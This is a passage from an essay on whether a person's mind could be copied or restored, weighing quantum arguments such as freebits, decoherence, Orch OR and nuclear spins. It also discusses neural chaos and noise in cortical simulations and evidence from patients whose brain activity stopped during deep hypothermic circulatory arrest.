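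Aaronson takes another objection more seriously. In this thought experiment, a deterministic computer runs a program that converses as well as a person. A gerbil moves around in a box, and sensors send its movements to the computer, which uses them to break ties between options. If the gerbil's movements involve Knightian uncertainty, so do the program's choices, and by Aaronson's standard the combined system has the same capacity for freedom as a human. Without the gerbil, the program loses that capacity, though it converses as well as before. It seems absurd that an animal unaware of the conversation could make such a difference. And if the gerbil contributes nothing important to the program's mind, it is unclear why similar noise inside a neuron would contribute anything important to Anna's.

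Aaronson answers that someone could easily swap the gerbil for another gerbil or a random number generator, and the computer would go on running the same program. It is less obvious that anyone could replace the microscopic noise in a brain without altering its thinking. The robots that scan Anna's synapses might miss something relevant at a smaller scale. Better robots that measured smaller and smaller features would eventually reach some that are partly quantum, and measuring those would change them.

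He concedes that this is not conclusive, because the smallest scale relevant to cognition may be many orders of magnitude larger than the scale at which the no-cloning theorem matters. In that case, the robots could record everything relevant to Anna's thinking and disturb only the equivalent of the gerbil.

### How much a measurement disturbs a protein

A short calculation gives some idea of the size of this gap. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, measuring an object's position to within Δx leaves its speed uncertain by at least

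Δv = ħ/(2mΔx),

where m is the object's mass. Take a protein of 100 kilodaltons, which has a mass of about 1.7 × 10⁻²² kilograms, and suppose that a scanner locates it to within one nanometre, a fraction of its own width. The minimum disturbance to its speed is about 0.0003 metres per second.

Heat already moves the protein about 16,000 times faster than this disturbance would. At body temperature, its typical speed in any one direction is √(kT/m), or about 5 metres per second. Collisions with water randomise its velocity within a few trillionths of a second, and in that time the disturbance would move it about 10⁻¹⁵ metres, roughly the width of a proton. For the minimum disturbance to equal the thermal motion, the scanner would have to locate the protein to within 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ metres, less than a thousandth of the width of an atom.

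The margin shrinks for lighter particles. Locating a calcium ion to within a nanometre disturbs its speed by at least 0.8 metres per second, compared with a thermal speed of about 250 metres per second. For an electron, the disturbance would be about 58,000 metres per second, close to the thermal speed of a free electron. The gap that Aaronson concedes is therefore probably real if Anna's memories and decisions depend on which proteins are where, but it might disappear if they depend on the states of individual electrons.

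A real probe would do much more damage than the minimum. An X-ray with a wavelength of one nanometre delivers about 46,000 kT of energy when a molecule absorbs it, hundreds of times what is needed to break a bond between carbon atoms. Microscopes can locate fluorescent labels to about a nanometre with visible light, which is gentler, but labelling and illuminating every protein in a living brain would also cause damage. Aaronson quotes the physicist Niels Bohr, who suspected that investigating an animal finely enough to describe the role of single atoms would kill it. Bohr may be right about every practical method, but the uncertainty principle does not imply that locating an animal's proteins must kill it. The death of the original tissue also would not prevent a laboratory from scanning a preserved brain slice by slice.

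The calculation also applies only to the position and motion of whole particles. Some quantum properties, such as the spin of an atomic nucleus, respond very weakly to thermal jostling. If the brain used such properties, measuring protein positions would miss something important.

### How long superpositions last in neurons

Decoherence is the loss of quantum superposition through interaction with the surroundings, and it is extremely fast in warm, wet tissue. *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (Tegmark, 1999) gives the example of a tiny grain in a jar of water, in a superposition of two places a centimetre apart. The first water molecule to bounce off the grain carries away information about its location, which for all practical purposes ends the superposition, but the collision hardly changes the grain's motion. A system can therefore be almost free of friction and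 still lose its superpositions at once. Tegmark thinks some advocates of quantum minds have overlooked this distinction between friction and decoherence.

Tegmark applies the same reasoning to a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so the superposition would put those ions on both sides at once, in positions roughly ten nanometres apart. A collision that reveals the position of any one ion ends the superposition. Tegmark calculates that collisions with other ions or with water would end it in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, and the electrical influence of a nearby ion would end it in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Firing takes at least 10⁻⁴ seconds. The conclusion also holds for smaller neurons, since even one so small that only a single ion crossed would decohere in about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology*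 (2007) also concludes that superpositions in the brain would end many orders of magnitude too soon to affect thought.

Whether a neuron is firing is therefore ordinary information, which the no-cloning theorem does not prevent anyone from copying. Tegmark extends the argument to any undiscovered process that might keep a superposition going for longer. He reasons that if thoughts correspond to patterns of firing, such a process could affect thoughts only by influencing neurons, and it would decohere as soon as it did.

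This is strong evidence against the idea that the brain's ordinary signals form a large quantum computer, but weaker evidence against freebits. A freebit only needs to keep its state until it affects whether a neuron fires, and the decoherence that follows is part of the amplification. Tegmark's numbers do not rule out an unknown state that influences a neuron once and then disappears.

### Microtubules

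The best-known theory of a quantum mind comes from the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff. Penrose argues that human understanding involves something no computation can reproduce. He and Hameroff locate it in microtubules, hollow cylinders of a protein called tubulin that help cells keep their shape. In their theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), tubulin molecules enter superpositions of different shapes. A process related to gravity eventually collapses the superpositions, and the collapses produce conscious moments.

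Tegmark calculated that a superposition in a microtubule lasts about 10⁻¹³ seconds, far too short for Orch OR. In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński accept that superpositions of a neuron firing and not firing are unlikely, but they reject his figure for microtubules. Tegmark had modelled an electrical kink that travels along the microtubule and is in two places at least 24 nanometres apart. Orch OR requires only that atomic nuclei in the protein be displaced by about their own width, which is some ten million times smaller. In Tegmark's formula, the lifetime is inversely proportional to this distance. With this and other corrections, Hagan and colleagues get a lifetime of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, and they suggest that ordered water around the microtubules could extend it to 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds. They also object that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions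 last longer as temperature rises, the opposite of what one would expect.

Under other assumptions, *Quantum Models of Mind* reports lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ seconds for one model of a microtubule's interaction with its surroundings and 10⁻¹⁶ seconds for another. Published estimates differ by up to fifteen orders of magnitude. The smaller displacement in Orch OR also creates a difficulty, because if two arrangements of a protein differ too little to affect passing ions, it is hard to see how the rest of the neuron would respond to the difference.

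Most experiments on the theory have involved anaesthesia. According to *Quantum theories of consciousness*, rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules were harder to anaesthetise with isoflurane, and other researchers have broadly replicated the effect. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* cites evidence that anaesthetics reduce the movement of absorbed energy through microtubules. Wiest (2025) draws on such findings in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* to argue that a collective quantum state of microtubules is the physical basis of consciousness. He also cites measurements of living human brains that he interprets as signs of entanglement linked to consciousness and working memory.

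The anaesthesia results suggest that microtubules affect how easily an animal loses consciousness. But microtubules also support the cell and carry materials along it, so a drug that stabilises them could affect anaesthesia by ordinary chemical means. The optical findings are closer to quantum physics. Networks of the amino acid tryptophan in microtubules emit light cooperatively at 25 °C, and *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* proposes testing whether anaesthetics disrupt this emission at clinical doses. A positive result would strengthen the link to anaesthesia but wouldn't show that the effect lasts long enough to contribute to a thought. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* finds no empirical support for long-lived coherence in microtubules at body temperature and no demonstration that they perform quantum processing in living tissue.

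If Orch OR were correct, it might be impossible to copy what Anna is experiencing at noon. But that would not rule out copying her childhood memories. Even the theory's supporters expect its superpositions to last no more than about a second, so something else has to store what she remembers from the age of five.

### Nuclear spins

The physicist Matthew Fisher proposes a better-protected qubit, the nuclear spin of phosphorus. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) explains that a nucleus with spin ½, such as phosphorus, is the best candidate for a long-lived qubit in the brain. Phosphate ions can join with calcium to form Posner clusters, each with nine calcium atoms and six phosphates, which would shield the spins further. Phosphates in different clusters could become entangled. If the spins affected how clusters bind and release calcium,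 they could influence the chemistry neurons use to signal to one another.

Fisher's proposal has some indirect experimental support. *Spin quantum computing, spin quantum cognition* (2025) describes findings that lithium-6 and lithium-7 affect the mothering behaviour of rodents differently. The two isotopes are chemically almost identical but differ in nuclear spin, and lithium might replace the central calcium in a Posner cluster and so interact with the phosphorus spins. More recent experiments found that the isotopes also have different effects on how calcium phosphate forms in solutions similar to those in the body. Spin could explain both results. However, lithium-7 is about 17 percent heavier than lithium-6, so an experiment is evidence for spin only if it rules out effects of mass.

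There are doubts about the clusters too. *Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum* (2026) reviews studies suggesting that Posner clusters tend to take less symmetrical shapes than the one Fisher's proposal originally relied on to protect entanglement. In models, smaller clusters sometimes protect entanglement better. The review calls for experiments that detect the clusters forming in place, measure how long their spins stay coherent under relevant conditions, and demonstrate correlations between spins that no classical mixture could produce. Until someone does this, Fisher's proposal justifies further research but is only weak evidence that Anna's brain contains anything uncopyable.

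### Learning a quantum mind from its behaviour

Even if a mind did use quantum states, it might still be possible to copy it. Gidney (2016), in *Gradually Copying a Quantum Brain*, points out that a quantum detail can affect behaviour only by affecting something measurable. Each such effect reveals some information about the detail, and it is hard to see why a detail that never has one should count as part of who someone is.

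Gidney imagines moving the n qubits that matter into a quantum computer, without copying them, and letting the simulated brain keep running there. A separate classical computer starts with a description that treats every possible state of the qubits as equally likely. Whenever the simulation operates on the real qubits, the classical computer applies the same operation to its description. Whenever the simulation measures a qubit, the classical computer updates the description to fit the result. Over time, the description and the real state converge. Once the state is known, the no-cloning theorem no longer applies, and the laboratory can make any number of copies.

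The copies would be of Anna as she is at the end of this process. The measurements change her state along the way, so the method doesn't recover her exact state at noon on the first day. That may hardly matter to someone who wants psychological continuation, since Anna would have changed over those weeks anyway.

Gidney describes two cases in which the method breaks down. In the first, the mind depends on too many qubits. The classical description of n qubits is a table of 2ⁿ by 2ⁿ numbers, so forty qubits need about 10²⁴ entries, and a mind might depend on far more qubits than that. A more compact method might exist, but Gidney suspects the underlying problem is very hard. In the second case, new unknown states keep entering the brain, so the description never converges. He imagines people who exchange entangled qubits whenever they meet and later use them to prove who they are. A computer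 that simulated only one of these people could never work out the state of the shared qubits. A steady supply of new freebits would probably defeat the method in the same way, although Aaronson's picture would then need a source for them.

### An argument from relativity

Andrew Knight (2025), in *The Incompatibility of Special Relativity and Conscious State Duplication*, argues that nobody could copy a person's conscious state even if the brain had no special quantum properties. He derives a contradiction from three assumptions. The first, supervenience, is that some physical state is sufficient by itself to produce a particular person's conscious state. The second, identity, is that when this physical state develops into a later one that is also conscious, the same person experiences both. The third, copiability, is that someone could recreate the physical state elsewhere without stopping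 other instances of it from developing.

Suppose a laboratory records Anna's state, destroys the original, and creates two copies far apart in space. They wake so close together in time that light could not travel from one awakening to the other. They face different directions, so they have different experiences when they open their eyes. Knight asks which of these experiences Anna has.

Knight argues that Anna must have at least one copy's experiences, because each copy alone would have been enough to produce her, and nothing that happens to one can affect the other. She can't have both, since each copy's experience depends only on what happens where that copy is. She must therefore have exactly one copy's experiences, but nothing could determine which. The order in which the copies woke can't settle it, because under special relativity observers moving at different speeds disagree about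 the order of events that no signal could connect. Knight concludes that Identity or Copiability must be false. He gives a similar argument for copies made one after the other, in which what Anna experiences now would depend on whether someone makes another copy in the future. He counts resetting a brain to an earlier state as copying, so his conclusion would exclude that too.

Knight's argument depends less on relativity than its title suggests. He says it strictly requires only physical states that develop in regions cut off from one another. Two copies in adjacent sealed rooms would raise much the same problem.

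A critic would most likely deny Identity, as Knight expects. The critic can say that both copies continue Anna's life but are different people from then on. One sees the stars to the left and the other sees the stars to the right. Nobody sees both, and no signal has to pass between the copies. The contradiction arises only if everyone who continues Anna must be the same person, which is in doubt in branching cases.

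Knight defends Identity partly by arguing that science depends on it, because a scientist who sets up an experiment has to expect that she will be the same person when she reads the result. He also dismisses the usual thought experiments about dividing people as circular, because they assume the copying he means to disprove. But a critic need only assume that if copying were possible, a person could have two successors. The scientist's work seems to require memory, records and reliable reasoning, and each successor would have all three.

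Knight also replies that if the copies are not strictly Anna, then the laboratory has failed to copy her and his conclusion stands. This reply works for anyone who requires strict identity. But it gives no reason to think that a copy would lack Anna's memories, character or intentions, so it is not an argument against psychological continuation.

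## Noise and chaos in recorded and simulated brains

Even if quantum physics allows a laboratory to copy everything relevant in Anna's brain, the copy will contain small errors, because no instrument measures a voltage or a concentration perfectly. According to the chaos argument, these errors soon spoil the restoration. A system is chaotic if tiny differences between two starting states grow exponentially. In a chaotic brain, a slightly wrong voltage might make one neuron fire slightly early, which would change when other neurons fire. Before long, the restored Anna would be thinking something the original would not have thought.

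Let d be the difference between the restored brain and the original at the moment of restarting, measured, for example, as the average error in the neurons' voltages. After a time t, the difference is about d exp(Lt), where L is the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which differences grow. Let D be the difference at which the two brains count as doing different things. Setting d exp(Lt) equal to D and solving for t gives

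t = (1/L) ln(D/d),

which is how long the restored brain follows the original.

Suppose L is 10 per second, so a difference doubles about every 70 milliseconds. If the record's errors are a hundredth of D, the restored brain follows the original for about 0.46 seconds. A record a thousand times more accurate adds only ln(1000)/10, or about 0.7 seconds. For the restored brain to follow the original for a minute, the initial errors would have to be about 10²⁶⁰ times smaller than D, and no physical quantity in a brain has a value that precise. Shrinking the error in a molecule's position from a nanometre to the Planck length, below which distance has no clear meaning in current physics, would add only about six seconds.

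If L is anywhere near 10 per second, better scanners cannot make exact continuation last. But the formula assumes that small differences grow exponentially in a brain, and only experiments and models of neurons can show whether they do.

### What one extra spike does

London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, estimated what happens when one neuron in a living rat's cortex fires one extra spike. The disturbance grows if that spike causes more than one additional spike on average, and dies out if it causes less than one. The average depends on how many neurons each neuron connects to and how likely a single input is to make the receiving neuron fire when it otherwise would not.

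Anatomical studies had already shown that each neuron connects to 1,000 to 2,000 others. To estimate the probability that a spike in one neuron causes an extra spike in a neuron it connects to, the team recorded from 40 neurons in anaesthetised rats, in the part of the cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. They injected brief pulses of current, shaped like the current from a synapse, and counted the spikes in the next five milliseconds. They could not see the effect in any single trial, but over many trials the probability of an extra spike rose in proportion to the injected charge. For a connection of average strength, it was 0.019. Multiplying by 1,500 connections gives 28 extra spikes, give or take 13. If this growth continued unchecked, five rounds would produce about 17 million extra spikes.

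In practice, extra spikes also excite inhibitory neurons, and the extra excitation and inhibition partly cancel. Eventually the network produces extra and missing spikes at the same rate. London and colleagues calculate that each neuron's voltage would then vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts between trials, even if the network received identical input every time.

They tested the estimate by triggering about 13,000 single spikes across ten neurons while an electrode array recorded from nearby neurons. They had predicted that the neighbours' firing rate would rise by 0.04 to 0.08 spikes per second, and it rose by 0.03 to 0.065. This is good evidence that one spike has a measurable effect on the surrounding tissue. The figure of 28 is less direct because it also relies on published measurements of synaptic strength and assumes that inputs simply add up. The researchers also note that large, fast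 voltage changes, which can produce precisely timed spikes, may be more common in awake animals.

### Saving and resuming simulated tissue

Nobody can run a piece of living cortex twice from the same state, but researchers can do this with a simulation. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) used a detailed model of a small piece of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They ran the model, saved the state of every variable to disk, and resumed it twice from the same file, changing only the random numbers that generated the model's noise. They repeated this with 40 saved states.

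The two runs diverged so quickly that within 20 milliseconds the average voltage difference between corresponding neurons was more than half that between unrelated runs. The team fitted exponential curves to the first 40 milliseconds to measure how fast the similarity due to the shared starting state decayed. The time constant was 22.7 milliseconds when similarity was measured by the size of the voltage differences, and 11.5 milliseconds when it was measured by how closely the voltages rose and fell together. Faint traces of the shared starting state remained detectable for up to about 400 milliseconds.

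The saved record in this experiment was perfect, so the divergence came entirely from random events after the restart.

To test whether the network itself was chaotic, Nolte and colleagues made the model deterministic by giving both runs the same sequence of random numbers, then added a single spike to one neuron in one run. The runs still diverged, though more slowly. A tiny pulse of current, which at first shifted most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds, eventually made the runs diverge about as much.

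To test the noise without the network's amplification, the researchers recorded the spikes that each neuron received in one run and replayed them in later runs, so that a change in one neuron could no longer affect the others. Noise still made the voltages vary, but less than in the connected network. The rapid divergence in the full model therefore comes from noise that the network amplifies.

### Unreliable synapses and ion channels

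Most of this noise came from synapses. With only synaptic noise switched on, the runs diverged about as fast as they did with all noise sources on. With only ion-channel noise, they diverged much more slowly.

When a spike reaches a synapse, the release of a packet of neurotransmitter depends on a chain of chance events involving too few molecules for the randomness to average out. For one type of cortical neuron, Nolte and colleagues cite a release probability of about 50 percent in brain slices and an estimate of about 10 percent in the living animal. Synapses also occasionally release a packet without a spike.

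Sedigh-Sarvestani, Palmer and Contreras (2019), in *Thalamocortical synapses in the cat visual system in vivo are weak*, measured this unreliability in living cats. They recorded from connected pairs of neurons, one in the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes, and one in the visual cortex. Across 36 pairs, an average of 37 percent of the thalamic spikes produced no detectable response in the cortical neuron. Some of these may not have been failures of release, because inhibition arriving at the same moment could have hidden the response.

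Ion channels are noisy too, because heat makes them open and close partly at random. Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, tested how much this affects a neuron's firing by injecting current into neurons in slices of rat cortex, bypassing the synapses. When the current was constant, the spike times varied from trial to trial. When it fluctuated as natural input does, the neurons repeated the same spikes to within a millisecond. Spike generation therefore seems fairly reliable, and a neuron's unpredictability in the living brain must come largely from its input.

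The simulation is consistent with this but is not a full test of ion-channel noise, because only 1,137 of the model's neurons had randomly opening channels. Nolte and colleagues estimate that any missing noise source would have to move a neuron's voltage by about one millivolt to make the runs diverge faster than synaptic noise already does.

### Chaos and stability in theory

Cortical neurons receive strong excitation and strong inhibition that nearly cancel, so small fluctuations in their input determine when they fire. In the 1990s, Carl van Vreeswijk and Haim Sompolinsky analysed networks of simple on-off neurons in this balanced state. They found that small differences between network states grew faster than exponentially, which makes the Lyapunov exponent L, the exponential rate of growth, infinite. Later work on model neurons whose voltage leaks away between inputs found that very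 small disturbances died out, even though these networks also fired irregularly.

The disagreement is partly due to how the models represent the start of a spike. In *Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State*, Monteforte and Wolf (2010) used model neurons that include the instability from which a real spike develops. They found ordinary chaos, with a finite L. The chaos destroyed about one bit of information per spike per neuron, roughly as much as a spike in the sensory cortex carries about a stimulus.

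Monteforte and Wolf (2011), in *Reservoirs of Stability*, then showed that a network of the leaky neurons returns to its original path after a small enough disturbance, but usually ends up on a different path after a larger one. They picture each path as surrounded by a narrow "flux tube", within which the network returns to the path. After a single missing spike, the network's state typically moves away from its original path exponentially, at a rate of about 0.9 times the number of inputs per neuron times the firing rate. With 1,000 inputs and 10 spikes per second, the rate is 9,000 per second, so a thousandfold more precise record would keep a copy close to the original for less than a millisecond longer.

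Flux tubes weaken one part of the chaos argument. If brains had them, a record would not need unlimited precision, because any error small enough to stay inside the tube would correct itself. However, a single failed synapse can push the model out of its tube, and real synapses fail constantly. The tubes also narrow as the network grows. This stability might therefore protect a restored brain from very small recording errors, but it would not keep the brain on the original's path for long.

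In *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024) varied how abruptly a neuron's voltage rises at the start of a spike. A more abrupt start makes each neuron more unstable, but it also shortens the time in which an incoming signal can disturb the developing spike. Beyond a certain point, the second effect outweighs the first and the network enters what they call sparse chaos, with long, nearly stable periods between short bursts of intense instability. They think real cortical neurons operate this way. Their results also held in a model with 77,169 neurons and the layered wiring of real cortex.

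If they are right, a single value of L is only a long-run average, and a restored brain might follow the original closely for a while and then suddenly diverge. Their results also show that an emulation could be hard to check, because changing the start of the spike greatly altered the amount of chaos but left the neurons' firing rates and irregularity almost the same. An engineer who compared only those statistics might not notice that the emulation was far too sensitive or not sensitive enough.

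### What sensory input does

A network behaves differently when it receives signals from the senses. Nolte and colleagues took spikes that other researchers had recorded in the thalamus of rats during whisker movements and used them as input to their model. These inputs made up only 7 percent of the connections onto neurons in the layer that receives most of them, and even less in deeper layers. Yet some neurons fired at almost exactly the same times in independent runs, despite the noise.

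This reliability depended on signals from other cortical neurons as well as on direct thalamic input. When the team kept the thalamic input but replaced the cortical signals with ones from spontaneous activity, most of the reliability disappeared. The connections that amplify noise in an idle network therefore also help spread a reliable response.

Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, found similar reliability in mice that were using their whiskers to touch objects. More than 70 percent of the spikes they recorded came in brief periods just after a touch. Spike counts often varied as little as is mathematically possible, given that a neuron cannot fire a fraction of a spike. These findings are compatible with London and colleagues' results from anaesthetised rats. London and colleagues apply their conclusion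 to slowly changing stimuli and higher-order computation, and accept that a rapidly changing stimulus can produce precisely timed spikes.

The sights and sounds of a restaurant would therefore produce partly similar activity in the original Anna and a restored one. But this similarity would not show that the restored brain was following the original's train of thought. When Nolte and colleagues resumed two runs from the same saved state during the whisker input, the runs soon became no more alike than runs that had started from different states. Any remaining similarity came from the shared stimulus rather than the saved state. Private deliberation would probably diverge more, because the senses guide it less.

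### Whether divergence separates a copy from the original

This evidence makes lasting exact continuation very unlikely, but a brain that nobody has ever recorded or restarted is just as sensitive to small differences. If two versions of Anna's next minute at the table differed only in whether one molecule triggered the release of a packet at one synapse, they would diverge in the same way as a copy and an original. Her brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, each receiving roughly one spike per second, so about 10¹⁴ such chance events happen in it every second. A few small recording errors would add almost nothing to them.

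Divergence alone therefore cannot show that the restored person is not Anna. If it could, Anna would also stop being herself whenever a stray molecule affected a synapse.

The same sensitivity suggests that her thoughts do not depend on the exact pattern of spikes. If random releases scramble that pattern within a fraction of a second, a deliberation lasting several seconds cannot rely on it staying intact. The deliberation needs something that survives the scrambling, such as the average firing rate of a large group of neurons, and London and colleagues think that the cortex mainly uses such averages. This resembles the energy-barrier argument about memory, except that amplified noise, rather than heat alone, erases the detail. It does not rule out precise timing in brief responses to the senses.

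*Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network* describes a simulated network whose computation tolerates changes in its spikes. A little added noise noticeably shifted the spike times but had almost no effect on accuracy. Thirty times as much noise produced very different patterns of activity but only a modest increase in error. This shows that a spiking network can work this way, though not that every network in Anna's brain does.

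The comparison with stray molecules works only for errors in the brain's momentary activity. An error in one voltage soon disappears among the brain's own fluctuations, but a record that made every inhibitory synapse 5 percent too weak would change the probabilities of Anna's thoughts for as long as the error remained. Nolte and colleagues tested a similarly general change by varying the calcium concentration around their model neurons, which alters the release probabilities of all the synapses. Just above 1.25 millimoles per litre, the activity changed abruptly into all-or-nothing bursts, and earlier work had shown that the model loses its ability to distinguish stimuli in this state. Avoiding small systematic errors in the synapses may therefore matter more for statistical continuation than recording the exact time of every spike.

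### When a small difference changes a life

A critic can reply that small differences in the brain sometimes have large effects on a person's life. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* cites experiments in which stimulating a single neuron affected an animal's behaviour, although the stimulation produced a rapid train of spikes rather than just one. In *Noise in Attractor Networks in the Brain*, Webb, Rolls and colleagues (2011) simulated a decision-making network in which the nearly random timing of spikes acts as noise. When they increased that noise by using more realistic firing rates, the network left its undecided state sooner.

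If Anna is evenly torn between fish and pasta, a few failed synapses might determine which she chooses. The fish might make her ill, so she misses dinner with her sister and never meets the friend her sister was bringing. Years later, the Anna who ate the fish and the Anna who ate the pasta could have different jobs, friends and memories.

Noise and chaos are a good reason not to promise that the restored Anna will live the life the original would have lived, but a weaker reason to deny that she is a continuation of Anna. They could also change the course of an uninterrupted Anna's life, and nobody would say that a failed synapse had replaced her with someone else.

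The critic might still object that a laboratory's error, rather than an accident in Anna's own brain, would have set the course of her life. That objection would be serious if the laboratory could choose its errors to steer her decisions, but it is much less serious if the errors are random and no larger than her brain's own noise.

### Random input or part of the record

An emulation could replace synaptic noise with a random number generator, as the simulation of rat cortex did. Nolte and colleagues call runs with different random numbers equally valid. By this standard, a record of Anna would not have to specify which synapses will fail after she wakes. But some of what looks like noise in her brain might be structure.

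Some apparent noise is a signal from elsewhere. London and colleagues point out that activity from other brain areas might carry information about an animal's arousal or another internal state, but would look random to a researcher tracking only the stimulus. In Nolte and colleagues' model, spike counts varied less than they often do in living cortex. The team attributes the rest of the variation to input from outside the local tissue. Replacing that input with random numbers could erase part of what Anna was thinking or feeling.

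The emulation must also reproduce the probabilities of truly random events. In the model, a synapse's chance of releasing a packet depends on how recently spikes have arrived and on whether it has a packet ready. A record would need the lasting properties that set these chances. For a close match in the first moments after waking, it would also need to show which synapses had just used up their packets.

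The unreliability of synapses may even be useful. In simulations based on their recordings from cats, Sedigh-Sarvestani and colleagues found that variable and unreliable synapses made cortical neurons fire more by increasing the fluctuations in their voltage. Making every synapse in Anna's brain reliable could therefore change how it works, even if the average synaptic strength stayed the same.

Chaos also adds structure to neural activity. *Structured chaos shapes spike-response noise entropy in balanced neural networks* (2013) examined simulated networks that received changing input. Spike patterns across the whole network were at least ten times less variable than the behaviour of single neurons would suggest, although the average correlation between neurons was very low. An emulation that gave each neuron independent noise could therefore match every neuron separately and still produce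 many patterns that the real network never would. If the emulation reproduced the connections and the rules by which neurons affect one another, the correct structure should arise without being recorded separately.

A random number generator could not replace freebits. These experiments provide no evidence that freebits are a source of the noise, but the experiments were not designed to detect them.

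### What models of small tissue volumes leave out

The model that Nolte and colleagues saved and resumed has less than a millionth as many neurons as a human brain, and its data come from two-week-old rats. It omits direct electrical connections between neurons, signals from glial cells and the release of neuromodulators within the tissue. When the team surrounded the model with six similar ones, for a total of about 220,000 neurons, the central one diverged at nearly the same speed as before. This suggests that the speed of local divergence does not depend much on the model's size.

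A small block of sensory cortex does not show what happens when distant parts of a brain interact. Long-range connections might damp a local difference before it affects a decision, or they might amplify it. The block also has no preferences or plans, and no personality that a relative could recognize. Researchers can measure how fast its voltages diverge, but not how often such divergence changes what a person chooses.

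The model also cannot show how a difference in activity might lead to a difference in memory. If slightly different spikes strengthened slightly different synapses, the structures of the two brains would gradually diverge even though they started from identical records. That divergence might do little damage to Anna's existing memories, since her own brain has had similar noise for decades. More direct evidence comes from people and animals whose brain activity has almost completely stopped and then restarted.

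## Brains that stopped and started again

If a memory existed only as ongoing activity, stopping the activity would erase it. Surgeons sometimes stop the electrical activity of a patient's brain, hibernating mammals greatly reduce theirs every winter, and biologists have cooled worms and pieces of mouse brain until almost all molecular motion stopped. The memories and functions that return afterwards are evidence of which parts of a mind can survive without continuous activity.

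### Stopping a patient's brain

A surgeon repairing the aorta, the main artery leaving the heart, may have to stop the patient's blood flow completely. At normal body temperature, this would damage the brain within minutes. Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest gives the surgeon more time by cooling the patient first, because a cold brain needs much less oxygen.

With the patient under general anaesthesia, a heart-lung machine takes over the circulation and gradually cools the blood. Stecker, Cheung and colleagues (2001), in *Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, followed 109 patients through this stage with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Abnormal repeating waves appeared at an average of 29.6 °C. At 24.4 °C the activity broke up into bursts separated by near silence, and at 17.8 °C the recording went flat. But patients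 varied a lot, and only 60 percent had a flat recording by 18 °C or after 30 minutes of cooling. A flat recording was certain only below 12.5 °C or after more than 50 minutes of cooling.

The surgeon then stops the pump and operates while no blood is circulating. *Hypothermia during Surgical Treatment of Type A Aortic Dissection* estimates that this is safe for 20 to 30 minutes at temperatures between about 14 and 20 °C. After the repair, the machine restarts the circulation and warms the blood. In a companion paper, Stecker and colleagues report that the brain's responses to nerve stimulation returned first, then bursts of spontaneous activity, and finally continuous activity. They found that recovery did not simply reverse the steps of cooling. The risk of neurological impairment rose by a factor of 1.56 for each extra degree of warming a patient needed before continuous activity returned.

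A flat EEG does not prove that every neuron has stopped firing. According to *Perioperative electroencephalography in cardiac surgery with hypothermic circulatory arrest* (McDevitt, Gul and colleagues, 2022), researchers often count the brain as inactive if the EEG signal stays below two microvolts for two or three minutes. Scalp electrodes pick up the combined activity of many neurons, so they could miss scattered firing.

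Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, looked for signs of awareness during the arrest. Three of the nine patients with usable EEG recordings showed slow waves while their circulation was stopped. The team also played the words "apple, pear, banana" through headphones. None of the 35 patients they later interviewed remembered hearing the words, but three of them named those fruits when asked for the first three fruits that came to mind. The researchers consider this a possible sign of unconscious learning, but it is very weak evidence because many people would name those fruits anyway.

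### What patients keep and lose

Percy, Widman and colleagues (2009), in *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs*, sent questionnaires to 45 patients with mentally demanding jobs, and 29 replied. Their circulation had stopped for 17 to 54 minutes, with only cold to protect the brain. The patients rated themselves 3.01 on average, on a scale from 1 (much worse) through 3 (not much change) to 5 (much improved). Their relatives, who answered separately, rated them 3.00. Patients who had aortic surgery without circulatory arrest gave nearly the same answers.

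A questionnaire can miss subtle problems, and people who were doing badly may have been less likely to reply. Results from formal tests are less reassuring. In *Neurocognitive Dysfunction After Short (<20 Minutes) Duration Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest*, Hughes, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined 170 patients four weeks after surgery. About 40 percent had declined by at least one standard deviation in at least one of five areas of cognition. With five areas tested, some patients would cross that threshold through ordinary variation in their scores, but the figure is still high enough to be a concern.

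The electrical silence does not seem to be the main cause of the deficits. Hughes and colleagues found deficits in 37 percent of patients cooled below 20 °C and 43 percent of those kept between 24 and 28 °C, a range in which a flat EEG is rare. Surgeons in this trial also pumped some blood to the brain during the arrest, so its patients had a less complete interruption than Percy's. CTSNet's *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Effectively Preserves Neurocognitive Function* describes a smaller comparison in which 11 of 29 patients had cognitive deficits after circulatory arrest, as did 13 of 33 who had aortic surgery without it. In both groups, the deficits included some memory decline.

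Long arrests cause additional harm, because even a cold brain uses some oxygen and eventually runs out. *Neurocognitive Monitoring and Care During Pediatric Cardiopulmonary Bypass* reports that after one type of heart operation on infants, IQ scores are significantly lower if the arrest lasted more than 42 minutes.

These deficits matter greatly to patients, but they are much smaller than one would expect if long-term memory needed unbroken electrical activity. In that case, people would wake from the operation unable to recognise their families or remember their professions.

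### Cold accidents and hibernation

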